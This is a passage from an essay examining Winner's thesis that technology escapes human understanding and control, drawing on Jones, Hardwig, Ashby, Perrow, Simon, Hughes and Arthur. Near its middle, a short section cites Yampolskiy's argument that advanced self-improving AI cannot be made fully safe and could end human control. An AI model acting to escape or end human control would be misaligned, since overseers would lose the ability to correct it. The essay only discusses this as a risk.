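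People can get by with such shallow knowledge because others know the rest. Keil argued in *Folkscience* (2003) that people have only skeletal expectations about how things work and supplement them by relying on a division of cognitive labour. He later suggested in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that scientists may not differ much from laypeople in this respect.

### The burden of knowledge

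Inventors have to reach the edge of existing knowledge before they can add to it, so any limit on what one person can learn should affect them. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) tested this idea with American patents. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn. They can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field, and those who narrow their field need colleagues who know the rest.

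He gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip design. According to the account Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones used 2.1 million patents granted between 1975 and 1999, which name their inventors, and measured three trends:

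| Measure | How Jones measured it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Average number of inventors named on a patent | From 1.73 to 2.33, a rise of 35% |
| Age at first invention | Age at first appearance in the data, for people aged 25 to 35 who appeared after 1985 | Up by 0.66 years a decade |
| Specialisation | How often a solo inventor's next patent fell in a different technical field | Switching fell by about 6% a decade |

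Teams grew in all 36 technical categories he examined. He also compared fields by counting the earlier patents each invention built on, including the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventions that built on more patents tended to have larger teams, and their solo inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

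However, inventors in fields with more to learn did not start later. In 31 of the 36 categories, the average age at first invention was 29. Jones's explanation is that fewer people would enter a field that demanded much longer training without better pay. So people study for about as long in every field, and where there is more to learn, each person learns a smaller part of it.

Jones looked up 224,152 inventors on a website based on public records and found birth dates for only 56,281 of them, who were not a random sample. His measure of specialisation covers only solo inventors who applied for another patent within three years. Teams might have grown partly because firms became more willing to name junior staff on patents.

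*Against the burden of knowledge*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises other doubts, including that the rising age of authors and prizewinners may simply reflect an ageing population. This possibility somewhat weakens the evidence in *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) that the average age at notable inventions has risen over the past century. It weakens his patent evidence less, because there he looked only at people aged 25 to 35 and found a similar trend in narrower age bands.

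A more serious objection is that new ideas can make old knowledge unnecessary. Chemists do not need to learn alchemy, and symbolic algebra replaced many of the verbal and geometrical arguments that earlier mathematicians had used. The burden grows only if knowledge accumulates faster than people find ways to simplify it. The patent trends suggest that this happened in the late twentieth century, but they do not show that it must continue.

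Jones's figures provide some of the measurement that Winner's claim about specialisation lacked. But they concern invention, and teams of two or three people are weak evidence that nobody can comprehend a whole system.

### Whether a group can know what no member knows

Winner's definition allows groups to be knowers, so it matters whether a team can know something that none of its members does. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, discusses this question using a physics paper submitted in 1983 by 99 authors, who had measured the production of charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. One author, William Bugg, told Hardwig how the team worked. Building equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places examined more than two million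 photographs, measured 300,000 events and isolated the 47 they wanted.

Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and many of the researchers would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group was competent to design and build the equipment.

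Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of five people, labelled A to E, which can be illustrated with an aircraft. A metallurgist knows that an alloy will bear a certain load, and a structural engineer relies on her to calculate that the wing will hold. An engine tester knows the engines' thrust. A certifier relies on the tester and the structural engineer to conclude that the aircraft is safe, and an airline manager relies on the certifier. None of the five has all the evidence. Either the certifier and the manager know that the aircraft is safe without having the evidence themselves, or only the group knows it, and each of them should say "we know" instead of "I know". Hardwig leaves the choice to his readers, though he thinks they may find the second answer easier to accept. The remaining option is to deny that most scientific research produces knowledge.

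Hardwig's argument also weakens Winner's comparison with religion. A layperson can have good reasons to believe an expert without knowing the expert's reasons, because she can have grounds for thinking the expert has done the necessary work. Otherwise, he points out, people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture learned more. An airline passenger who has never studied aerodynamics still knows that thousands of flights land safely every day, and a run of crashes would change her mind. Hardwig says such a person has evidence only for the expert's competence, not for the belief itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) criticises that distinction, but the passenger's trust is reasonable on either view.

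It is still trust, however. In Hardwig's account, laypeople can expose only the more obvious frauds, and otherwise have to check one expert by asking others. When the best experts disagree, a layperson has to suspend judgement or choose on a non-rational basis. She may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert is lying or has an interest in the answer. That exception matters for technical systems because the people who understand a system best often work for the company that sells it.

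Group knowledge also depends on someone putting the pieces together, as the certifier does. The physicists met to argue over the analysis before they published. But it may be nobody's job to do this for the connections that trouble Winner. An electricity company, a gas supplier and a mobile operator can each know their own system well. If no one has studied how a failure in one would spread to the others, neither the individuals nor the group knows. A government could pay people to find out, and they would not need to know everything the three companies know. The premise therefore holds for individuals, but whether it holds for groups depends partly on how they organise their work.

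### Tools that might restore an overview

Winner found no intellectual tool that could unite the fragments of knowledge into an intelligible picture, though one reply to him is that better tools will eventually do so. He considered systems theory, computer science, artificial intelligence and new ways of coding large masses of information, and judged them useful for particular tasks.

He illustrates the failure with Ludwig von Bertalanffy, from whom Ellul borrowed the idea of a system. Bertalanffy thought that specialisation had shut physicists, biologists and social scientists into private universes. He wanted scientists in each field to build mathematical models of their systems and then compare them, looking for principles that held for systems of every kind. Some such principles do exist. For instance, the same equation describes bacteria multiplying in a dish and money earning compound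 interest. But a doctor cannot use it to choose an antibiotic, nor a banker to stop a run on the bank, because a principle that covers every system has to leave out most of what makes a particular one work or fail.

Bertalanffy himself grew disillusioned. He complained that students of systems science were receiving a technical training that turned a cure for over-specialisation into "another of hundreds of academic specialties". Winner concludes more generally that people can deal with complexity effectively only by dividing knowledge still further. He finds the same pessimism in the French poet Paul Valéry, who wrote in 1944 that our means of investigation and action had far outstripped our means of understanding. H. G. Wells, after decades of imagining a better-planned world, decided in 1945 that the human mind could no longer cope with the environment it had created. Both men wrote during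 or just after a world war, and their despair is weak evidence about what later tools might do. Winner's own verdict was about the tools of the 1970s, so newer tools could overturn it.

AI assistants already overturn part of this argument. Winner argued that non-specialists stay ignorant because learning about every arrangement around them would take too much time and effort. An assistant reduces that effort by answering questions about almost any specialty in ordinary language, so non-specialists have less excuse for ignorance than they did in 1977. A householder can ask what a valve on the boiler does, then ask about whatever was unclear in the answer.

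The claim that no one understands the whole system holds up better. An AI assistant can summarise how a city's water, power and telephone networks depend on one another, but a summary short enough for one person to absorb omits most of the connections, and the reader cannot tell from it whether the omitted ones matter. The assistant also does little to reduce relative ignorance, which depends on what a person understands rather than what he can look up. If AI also speeds up research, total knowledge grows faster and the gap between it and what one person understands widens.

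The user must also trust the assistant and, in Hardwig's terms, needs good reasons to believe that its answers are well founded. Reasons to trust a human expert include years of training and the judgement of other experts. For an assistant, the user can look at its record on similar questions and check some answers in a manual or with an engineer, but checking every answer would mean doing the work that the assistant had saved. The developers cannot fully vouch for the answers either, because they cannot explain in detail how the assistant produces them.

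*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust its source. The essay predicts that such illusions will increase as information becomes easier to obtain. Researchers could test this by adapting Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. One group would learn about a device from an AI assistant and another from a manual, and both would rate their understanding before explaining the device without help. If the first group rated their understanding higher but explained the device no better, the assistant would have increased their confidence but not their understanding.

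## Whether people can control what they do not understand

Someone may control a technical system even if no one understands all of it. The argument for autonomous technology therefore needs its second step, that control requires understanding. Winner supports this step at the end of his seventh chapter with examples of lapses in twentieth-century war. He admits that such lapses are rare, but thinks they happen often enough to show that technological society is less reliable than people had hoped.

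### Winner's cases

In the summer of 1966, American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam to cut its supplies to the war in the South and break its will to fight. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon, studied the results and found no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war at its current level. The bombing had also made the North Vietnamese government more popular. Military analysts had missed this because they assessed the bombing and the ground war separately. They counted wrecked bridges, roads and railway tracks but did not systematically study how the damage affected the fighting in the South.

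The bombing of North Vietnam shows that a large organisation can act for a long time without learning whether its actions work. It does not show that complexity made learning impossible, since one study answered the question. President Johnson continued the bombing, with pauses and restrictions, for two years after the Pentagon received the study's report, until the autumn of 1968, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why it went on.

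Winner's second case is the German mobilisation of 1 August 1914. When Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered it, he set off the Schlieffen plan, which sent most of the army west to defeat France before it turned on Russia. Just one of the army's 40 corps needed 6,010 railway cars, and the timetable specified how many train axles would cross a given bridge in a given time. Later that day the Kaiser heard from his ambassador in London that Britain might keep France neutral. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke replied that he could not, because the arrangements had taken a year and an army that turned east now would be a disorganised mob without supplies.

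Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman, who gives reasons to doubt Moltke. In *The Guns of August* she reports that General von Staab, the head of the railway division, later published charts to prove that he could have moved four of the seven armies east by 15 August. The general staff had also revised a plan for an eastern campaign every year until 1913. Winner concedes that the evidence suggests someone could have halted the plan, but says this was no comfort to the Kaiser, who found that his order had no effect.

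If Staab was right, the mobilisation was still under human control, and the people who knew how to redirect it worked for Moltke, who had said that nobody could. The Kaiser, like Hardwig's layperson, had to rely on an expert with an interest in the answer. He did not need to understand railways, but he did need a second opinion. His ignorance meant that control passed from him to Moltke.

Winner also argues that complexity dissolves responsibility. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps, claimed at his trial in 1961 that he had been a small cog in a vast system. Lawyers for Lieutenant William Calley made a similar argument about the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, while Calley's superiors said they had not known what was happening in the field. Responsibility matters for control because people who expect to answer for harm have a reason to prevent it. Winner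 cites a retired general who noticed in war games that officers whose weapons killed from far away were more willing to use enormous firepower.

One general's impression is weak evidence, and courts convicted both Eichmann and Calley. But no court convicted any of Calley's superiors, so Winner is right that a long chain of command can protect the people at the top. Some of their ignorance may also be deliberate. Winner describes "plausible deniability", in which officials arrange beforehand not to receive damaging information. Complexity makes this easier, but those officials could still choose to find out.

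In each of these cases, people lacked particular facts, avoided them, or relied on someone with a reason to mislead them. None of the cases shows that ignorance must reduce control regardless of who is in charge. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, offers a more general argument.

### The law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct states that something can take. A regulator, such as a thermostat or a pilot, is anything that keeps outcomes within acceptable limits despite disturbances. Under the law, a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as the variety of its own responses allows.

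Ashby derived the law from a game played on a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The disturbance comes first, and the regulator then picks a response. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always gave the same response, every disturbance would produce a different outcome.

Suppose a plant faces 12 possible disturbances, its operator has 3 responses, and the same response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so the operator can bring that outcome about for at most 3 of the 12. Across all 12 disturbances, there must be at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, she will fail against at least 9 disturbances, however clever she is. To get the same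 outcome every time, she would need at least 12 responses.

Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In base 2, the example becomes 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, which is enough to distinguish four outcomes. The law follows from how outcomes can be arranged in a table, so no invention could overturn it. But it applies only where the assumption holds, and it gives only a minimum, so an operator who chooses badly will get more than four outcomes.

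The assumption often fails because something absorbs disturbances before anyone responds. Ashby gave the example of a tortoise's shell, which makes many different blows and bites have the same negligible effect. If every outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls by a factor of *k*. In the plant, a buffer that gave each pair of disturbances the same effect would reduce the minimum from four to two.

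Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is false. A bacterium, for example, can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet these two actions are normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons in a complicated environment.

Ashby applied the law to dictators. He concluded that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", because one man can take in and choose between only so many things. He added that this claim still had to be tested. A dictator can appoint subordinates to respond to more situations, but then the subordinates make many of the choices. The law supports the claim that no single person controls a large system, but it gives no reason to think that an organisation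 cannot, since an organisation can respond to more situations by adding people and equipment.

Ashby also denied that size alone makes a system hard to control. The difficulty comes from the variety of disturbances, which is often smaller than it looks because disturbances repeat or occur together. He imagined a water bath that is disturbed 400 times in a year, each time by a cold draught, a patch of sunshine or a cold object. There are 3^400 possible sequences, more than anyone could list, but a device with one correct response to each kind of disturbance can handle all of them.

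To use such a device, the owner needs to know which response suits which disturbance, but not why the response works. A nurse can follow a chart that matches insulin doses to blood-sugar readings without knowing how insulin acts on cells. The law requires enough responses and enough information to choose among them, which is much less than the understanding Winner thinks people have lost.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

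Conant and Ashby (1970) later tried to prove, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, that anyone who wants to control a complex system has to model it. If a model is a form of understanding, the second step of the autonomy argument would follow.

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a system, a regulator, and outcomes that depend on both. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always taking the action whose outcome is more common overall, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator could keep just one of them. The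 simplest optimal regulator thus has exactly one action for each state, which is why Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system.

This is a very weak sense of "model". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the researcher John Wentworth points out that it would include a regulator that merely copied the system's state as its output, or one that did the same thing in every state, if that worked best. Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator already knows the system's state perfectly, although working out that state is much of what a model is supposed to help with. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but called these "unnecessarily complex".

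Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator does need a model in a fuller sense. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions while storing as little information as it can, and information that arrives later has to determine which of many possible tasks it will face. A doctor writing a short handover note at the end of a shift is in a similar position. She does not know what will go wrong overnight, so the note has to cover whatever could matter to any likely decision. Wentworth proves that the smallest record that still allows the best decisions contains exactly what the evidence implies about the probable state of the system.

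Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem in another way. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting states, it and its environment will stay within an acceptable range indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them with new information. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. This accounts for the many simple robots and simulated creatures that perform tasks without an obvious internal model.

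None of these results shows that a person must understand a system to control it. Wentworth's result comes closest, but it concerns the best possible control with limited memory, and people usually settle for control that is good enough. The model also does not have to be in a person's head. A pilot can use an autopilot to hold a course without being able to write down the equations of flight it contains.

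### Normal accidents

Mathematics therefore does not settle how much people must understand to control a system, and accidents provide more direct evidence. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone who works on them is careful. He attributed these accidents to interactive complexity and tight coupling.

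Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, so that a fault in the first can appear as a puzzling change in the second. On an assembly line, by contrast, workers can see where a fault is and what it will affect. Tight coupling means that processes follow quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, so that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Perrow classified systems by both properties:

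| | Predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Charles Perrow thought "system accidents", in which several small failures combine unexpectedly and spread, would happen mainly in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the department can postpone it.

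Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It unfolded as follows:

1. At about four in the morning, the main pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The generators normally carried heat away from the reactor.
2. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance, so the water did not get through.
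3. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped.
4. An indicator light went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.
5. Emergency pumps forced more water into the reactor. But steam in the circuit was pushing up the water level on a gauge, so the operators thought there was too much water and reduced the flow, as their training had taught them to do.
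6. After about two hours, someone who had just arrived realised that water was escaping, and the operators closed a second valve to stop the leak. More than half of the core melted, but the containment building held.

The first four steps each include a failure that the operators could easily have handled on its own. Together, the failures made the instruments misleading, and the operators' training made matters worse. The operators had controls that could have saved the reactor but did not know which to use. This is better evidence than any of Winner's cases that people can lose control of a technology because they do not understand it.

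Perrow also thought that such systems need two incompatible forms of organisation. Tight coupling requires central command, because responses must be fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But complex interactions require local discretion, because only operators close to the equipment can make sense of small, unexpected failures. He found no clear solution short of an expensive redesign.

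The theory explains fewer disasters than its name suggests. *Accidents, Normal* says that the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl and on the space shuttle Challenger were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. It adds that such accidents are far more common than system accidents, and attributes them partly to pressure to produce more. The theory also does not predict how often system accidents will happen, so a long run of safe operation cannot refute it.

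### The CrowdStrike outage

A later accident outside heavy industry also tests the theory. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration file to Windows computers that used its software. According to the company's own analysis, the file contained a rule that needed 21 inputs, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. The mismatch had stayed hidden because earlier files accepted any value for the last input, and a fault in CrowdStrike's checking software let the new file through. When the program tried to read the missing input, it accessed memory it should not have and crashed. Because the program ran at the core of Windows, the computer crashed too, often again at every restart.

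CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

The outage fits Perrow's account of tight coupling very well. Customers had no way to delay this kind of file, and CrowdStrike sent it to all of them without trying it on a small group first. The outage fits his account of complexity less well. Several small faults did combine, but a test with a real value in the last input would have exposed them, and CrowdStrike's engineers quickly worked out what had happened. Afterwards the company began to release such files in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. Staged release limits the harm without requiring the company to foresee every bug, because a faulty file that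 reaches only a thousand computers at first does little damage.

Perrow recommended abandoning or shrinking the most dangerous systems, or redesigning them so that their interactions were simpler and their coupling looser. Air traffic controllers had already done something similar when they separated aircraft into narrow routes. If people can make systems easier to control in this way, Perrow's theory is a warning about particular designs, not proof that technology in general escapes control.

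### Control by feedback and separate parts

The most familiar way to control something without understanding it is feedback. A thermostat keeps a room warm with no information about the weather or open doors. Engineers call this regulation by error, because the regulator responds to the gap between the actual and desired results without needing a theory of what caused it.

Ashby explained that a regulator using feedback detects a disturbance only through its effect on the result, so some error has to occur before the regulator can act. If it held a temperature perfectly constant, it would receive no information. For this reason, Conant and Ashby called regulation by error a primitive method. They contrasted it with regulation that responds to the cause of the error, as when cold air on a cow's skin makes its body produce more heat before its blood has cooled. Ashby still thought feedback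 was of the greatest practical importance, because small errors can supply the information that prevents large ones.

Feedback works better when people can tell which part of a system has gone wrong. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that most complex systems are "nearly decomposable". Their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups, so someone can study or repair one group for a while without knowing the details of the others. For example, a plumber can replace the pipes in one flat's kitchen without knowing how the neighbours' pipes are arranged.

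Simon illustrated the advantage with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each had 1,000 parts. Tempus put his together one part at a time, and if he stopped to answer the telephone, the unfinished watch fell to pieces. Hora built stable units of ten parts, combined ten of these into a larger unit, and made the watch from ten of the larger units. When he was interrupted, only the unit he was working on fell apart.

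If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus's chance of adding the 1,000 parts of a watch without interruption is 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, but his chance of finishing any one of them at the first attempt is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. A more exact calculation gives about 2,000, which still makes Tempus far slower. Simon counted only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, but most of them succeed and take ten.

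Simon's story explains why systems made of stable parts are easier to build, and the same structure makes them easier to understand and repair. But the parts are only approximately separate, and people often link them more closely to save money. A chemical company that reuses waste heat from one stage of a process in another burns less fuel, but its engineers then have to consider both stages together. Simon gives a good reason to expect separable parts in systems that have survived for a long time, but less reason to expect them in new systems built for speed or low cost.

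### Order without an overview

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a whole society can also manage without central understanding. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he observed that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for cargo. No planner could collect all of it, but Hayek thought prices let people use it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it or switch to another metal, though hardly any of them need to know why tin has become scarce.

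Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued that government officials cannot compare every policy with every goal, and should instead consider small changes to existing policies. An official then needs to understand only the decision in front of her. If she neglects something important, another agency or interest group will probably object, because each important value tends to have its own "watchdog". Lindblom called this method "muddling through" and thought that it often served society's values better than any attempt at a complete plan.

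Winner replies that Lindblom has revived Adam Smith's invisible hand without showing why it should always do good. In Lindblom's account, each group looks after its own concerns and the whole somehow turns out well. Winner asks whether this still works when systems become very complex or change very fast. In modern cities, he argues, technical improvements made for good reasons have together produced confusion and social harm on a huge scale. He suspects that a malevolent invisible hand may be at work beside the benevolent one.

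Winner gives no way to tell when the harmful effects will prevail, but both theories contain part of an answer. Prices carry information only about things that people pay for, so a factory can poison a river without its customers learning of it from any price. Lindblom himself wrote that societies can admit certain kinds of change "only if they occur slowly". His method also needs watchdogs who notice the harm and have enough power to object. It works better for adjusting a city's bus fares than for deciding whether to build a dam, because a city can't test a dam by building a tenth of it.

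Hayek and Lindblom answer only part of the autonomy argument. They show that millions of people can produce an orderly result that none of them planned, so a society nobody understands need not fall into chaos. They do not show that anyone decides where the society is going. Someone who holds the weaker reading of the argument, that nobody steers technical development, could accept most of what Hayek says about markets. To answer that reading, critics need cases in which people correct a system on purpose.

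### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control, an electricity company and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, all of which ran hazardous operations with remarkably few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, learning from mistakes, backup staff and equipment, and leaders who put safety first. They also found an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central and local authority. Carriers follow a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but when aircraft are landing, whoever is best placed to make a decision makes it, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing if he sees danger.

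The American political scientist Scott Sagan compared this theory with Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose this case because it was a difficult one for Perrow's theory. The armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. But he found records of many near misses in the archives.

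During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

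Sagan also found that backups can create new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Crews had been flying over the area so that, if the American radar station there ever fell silent, they could report whether it had survived. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have destroyed both the station and the aircraft, and commanders might have mistaken this for a Soviet attack. He also found that rivalry between units and fear of blame often kept organisations from learning from such events. *Accidents, Normal*, which sides with Perrow, reports that high-reliability theory fared worse in Sagan's comparison.

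Sagan showed that careful organisations still have dangerous, unforeseen failures, as Perrow predicted. But someone or something stopped each near miss before it became a catastrophe, and at Volk Field a person reached the runway in time. The two theories are also compatible, because good organisation can make accidents much rarer while complex interactions can still prevent anyone from ruling them out. Whether that is safe enough depends on how much harm a single accident would do.

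### When control survives ignorance

Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, and scientists still cannot fully explain how these drugs produce unconsciousness. Yet anaesthetists control them well. They watch the patient's breathing, heart rate and blood pressure throughout the operation and can see within minutes whether a dose was too high. If breathing weakens, they can ventilate the patient while they deal with the cause, and the drug wears off when they stop giving it. Their success depends on being able to detect and correct errors quickly, which was not possible in most of the failures described above.

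The first condition is reliable feedback. Someone has to measure the result that matters soon enough to act on it. In 1966 the Pentagon had plenty of data on bridges but not on the enemy's ability to fight. At Three Mile Island, an indicator showed operators the command sent to the valve, but none showed the valve's position.

People also need to separate the parts of a system. If they can isolate a faulty part, they can protect the rest before they know what has gone wrong, as an electrician does when she switches off one circuit in a house. Separation also improves feedback, because people can change one part at a time and see the effect. It usually has drawbacks, such as lower efficiency or the need for spare capacity, and the people who bear them may not be the ones it protects.

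Whether people have time to correct a fault depends on how quickly the harm spreads compared with how quickly they can notice it and respond. CrowdStrike's 78-minute response would have been quick for a fault that spread over weeks, but it was much too slow for a file that reached millions of computers almost at once. Automatic controls can respond faster than people, but they handle only the kinds of fault their designers thought of, and they add new parts that can fail. Slowing the process down is often safer because it also gives people time to respond to faults that nobody imagined.

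Finally, the errors have to be reversible, or at least small enough to survive. Asbestos shows the danger when they are not. Builders valued it because it resists fire, but the cancers it causes often appear decades after workers breathe in the fibres. By the time the harm was plain, the material was in millions of buildings, and doctors could not undo the harm to those workers.

The case for control without understanding is weakest on the last condition. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that partial safety is no safety when a system could destroy humanity, and that advanced AI cannot be made completely safe. This standard is far stricter than the one people apply to aircraft or anaesthetics, but it is reasonable for the worst case he considers, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. Regulation by error depends on correcting errors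 after they occur, and people could not correct an error that ended their control. Unless they could rule out such an error, they would have to understand the system before running it, or not build it.

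## How large technical systems become hard to change

People may know exactly what is wrong with a technology and still keep it because too much else has come to depend on it. The fourth step of the autonomy argument is that institutions cannot supply the control that individuals lack, because investment and competition constrain them too. Thomas Hughes (1923–2014), an American historian of technology who studied the growth of electric power, gave the best account of how investment does this.

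### Technological momentum

In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared electricity supply in the United States, Germany and Britain. He treated power stations and cables as parts of larger systems that also included manufacturers, utility companies and banks. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) stresses that, in his account, the course of technology depends on social pressures as well as on what the science and materials allow, and is not driven by technology itself or by inventors alone.

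Hughes calls the growing resistance of such a system to change "technological momentum." A power company, for example, takes out thirty-year loans. Its engineers spend their careers learning one kind of equipment, and colleges train more people to run it. Manufacturers build factories to supply the parts, legislators write rules around the existing companies, and customers buy appliances that work at only one voltage. These people have reason to resist a change that would make them lose something, even if they don't think the system is the best one possible.

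High fixed costs also give managers a reason to make the system grow. Suppose a power station can supply 100 megawatts and costs $10 million a year in interest and upkeep, however much electricity it sells. If customers use 30 megawatts on average, this comes to about $38 per megawatt-hour. If they use 60, it falls to $19. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, therefore sought tram lines, factories and households with appliances as customers, so that his generators would stand idle for fewer hours.

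Few people depend on a young system, so others can shape or block it more easily. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with Hughes, describes how nervous town councils in Victorian England delayed electrification for many years. Britain's small local suppliers also lasted for decades before a national grid replaced them. According to the magazine, such episodes convinced Hughes that technology is "quite tamable" if people keep track of how it has interacted with society.

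Hughes had already used the idea of momentum in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry's use of hydrogenation, the process of combining a substance with hydrogen. In 1913 BASF opened a plant at Oppau that combined hydrogen with nitrogen to make ammonia, the raw material for fertilisers and explosives. The reaction needed about 200 times atmospheric pressure and a temperature of around 500°C, and Carl Bosch's engineers had spent years learning to build vessels that could withstand both. During the First World War a British blockade cut off Germany's supply of Chilean nitrate, and the government helped BASF build a much larger plant at Leuna.

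After the war BASF had an expensive plant and a staff with rare skills, and its managers looked for other things to make with them. In 1923 the company began producing methanol by a similar process. It then turned to making petrol by combining coal with hydrogen. BASF became part of the conglomerate IG Farben in 1925, and Leuna started producing synthetic petrol in 1927.

The plan relied on forecasts that the world would soon run short of oil. Instead, drillers found much more, and then the Depression cut demand. By the early 1930s petrol from Leuna cost several times as much as imported petrol, and some of IG Farben's directors wanted to give up. But in December 1933 the company signed a contract with the new Nazi government, which guaranteed it a profitable price for ten years. Hughes argued that IG Farben's commitment to hydrogenation had helped draw the company towards the regime.

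IG Farben's managers moved from one product to the next because their staff knew how to, even though nobody had built the ammonia plant in order to make petrol. This is close to Ellul's image of an engine that pushes from behind. Skills and equipment can have this effect in other industries, perhaps including AI, where companies are investing heavily in data centres. But IG Farben's directors disagreed about whether to go on, which shows that they still had a choice.

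### Lock-in through increasing returns

IG Farben had a great deal of money at stake, but the economist Brian Arthur showed that people can also find a technology hard to abandon when no company owns or promotes it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. They choose at random at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it because driving against the traffic is dangerous. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one. Paying a few drivers to switch afterwards would not get the rest to change sides.

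Economists say that an option has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Sometimes this happens because people benefit from using the same standard, as drivers do. In other cases, experience with a technology helps engineers to improve it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, used a table of payoffs to show how people who each choose sensibly can end up with the worse technology. These are some of its figures, as the economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces them:

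| People who have already adopted the same technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

People choose one at a time. The first person would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so she picks A. Her choice slightly raises the payoff from A and leaves B's at 4, so everyone after her has even more reason to pick A. If the payoffs rise steadily between the columns, 100 people who all choose A receive 1,495 in total, but they would have received 1,885 if they had all chosen B. Still, none of them chose badly, because the first 30 would each have received less if everyone had chosen B, and nobody could have gained by being the only one to switch.

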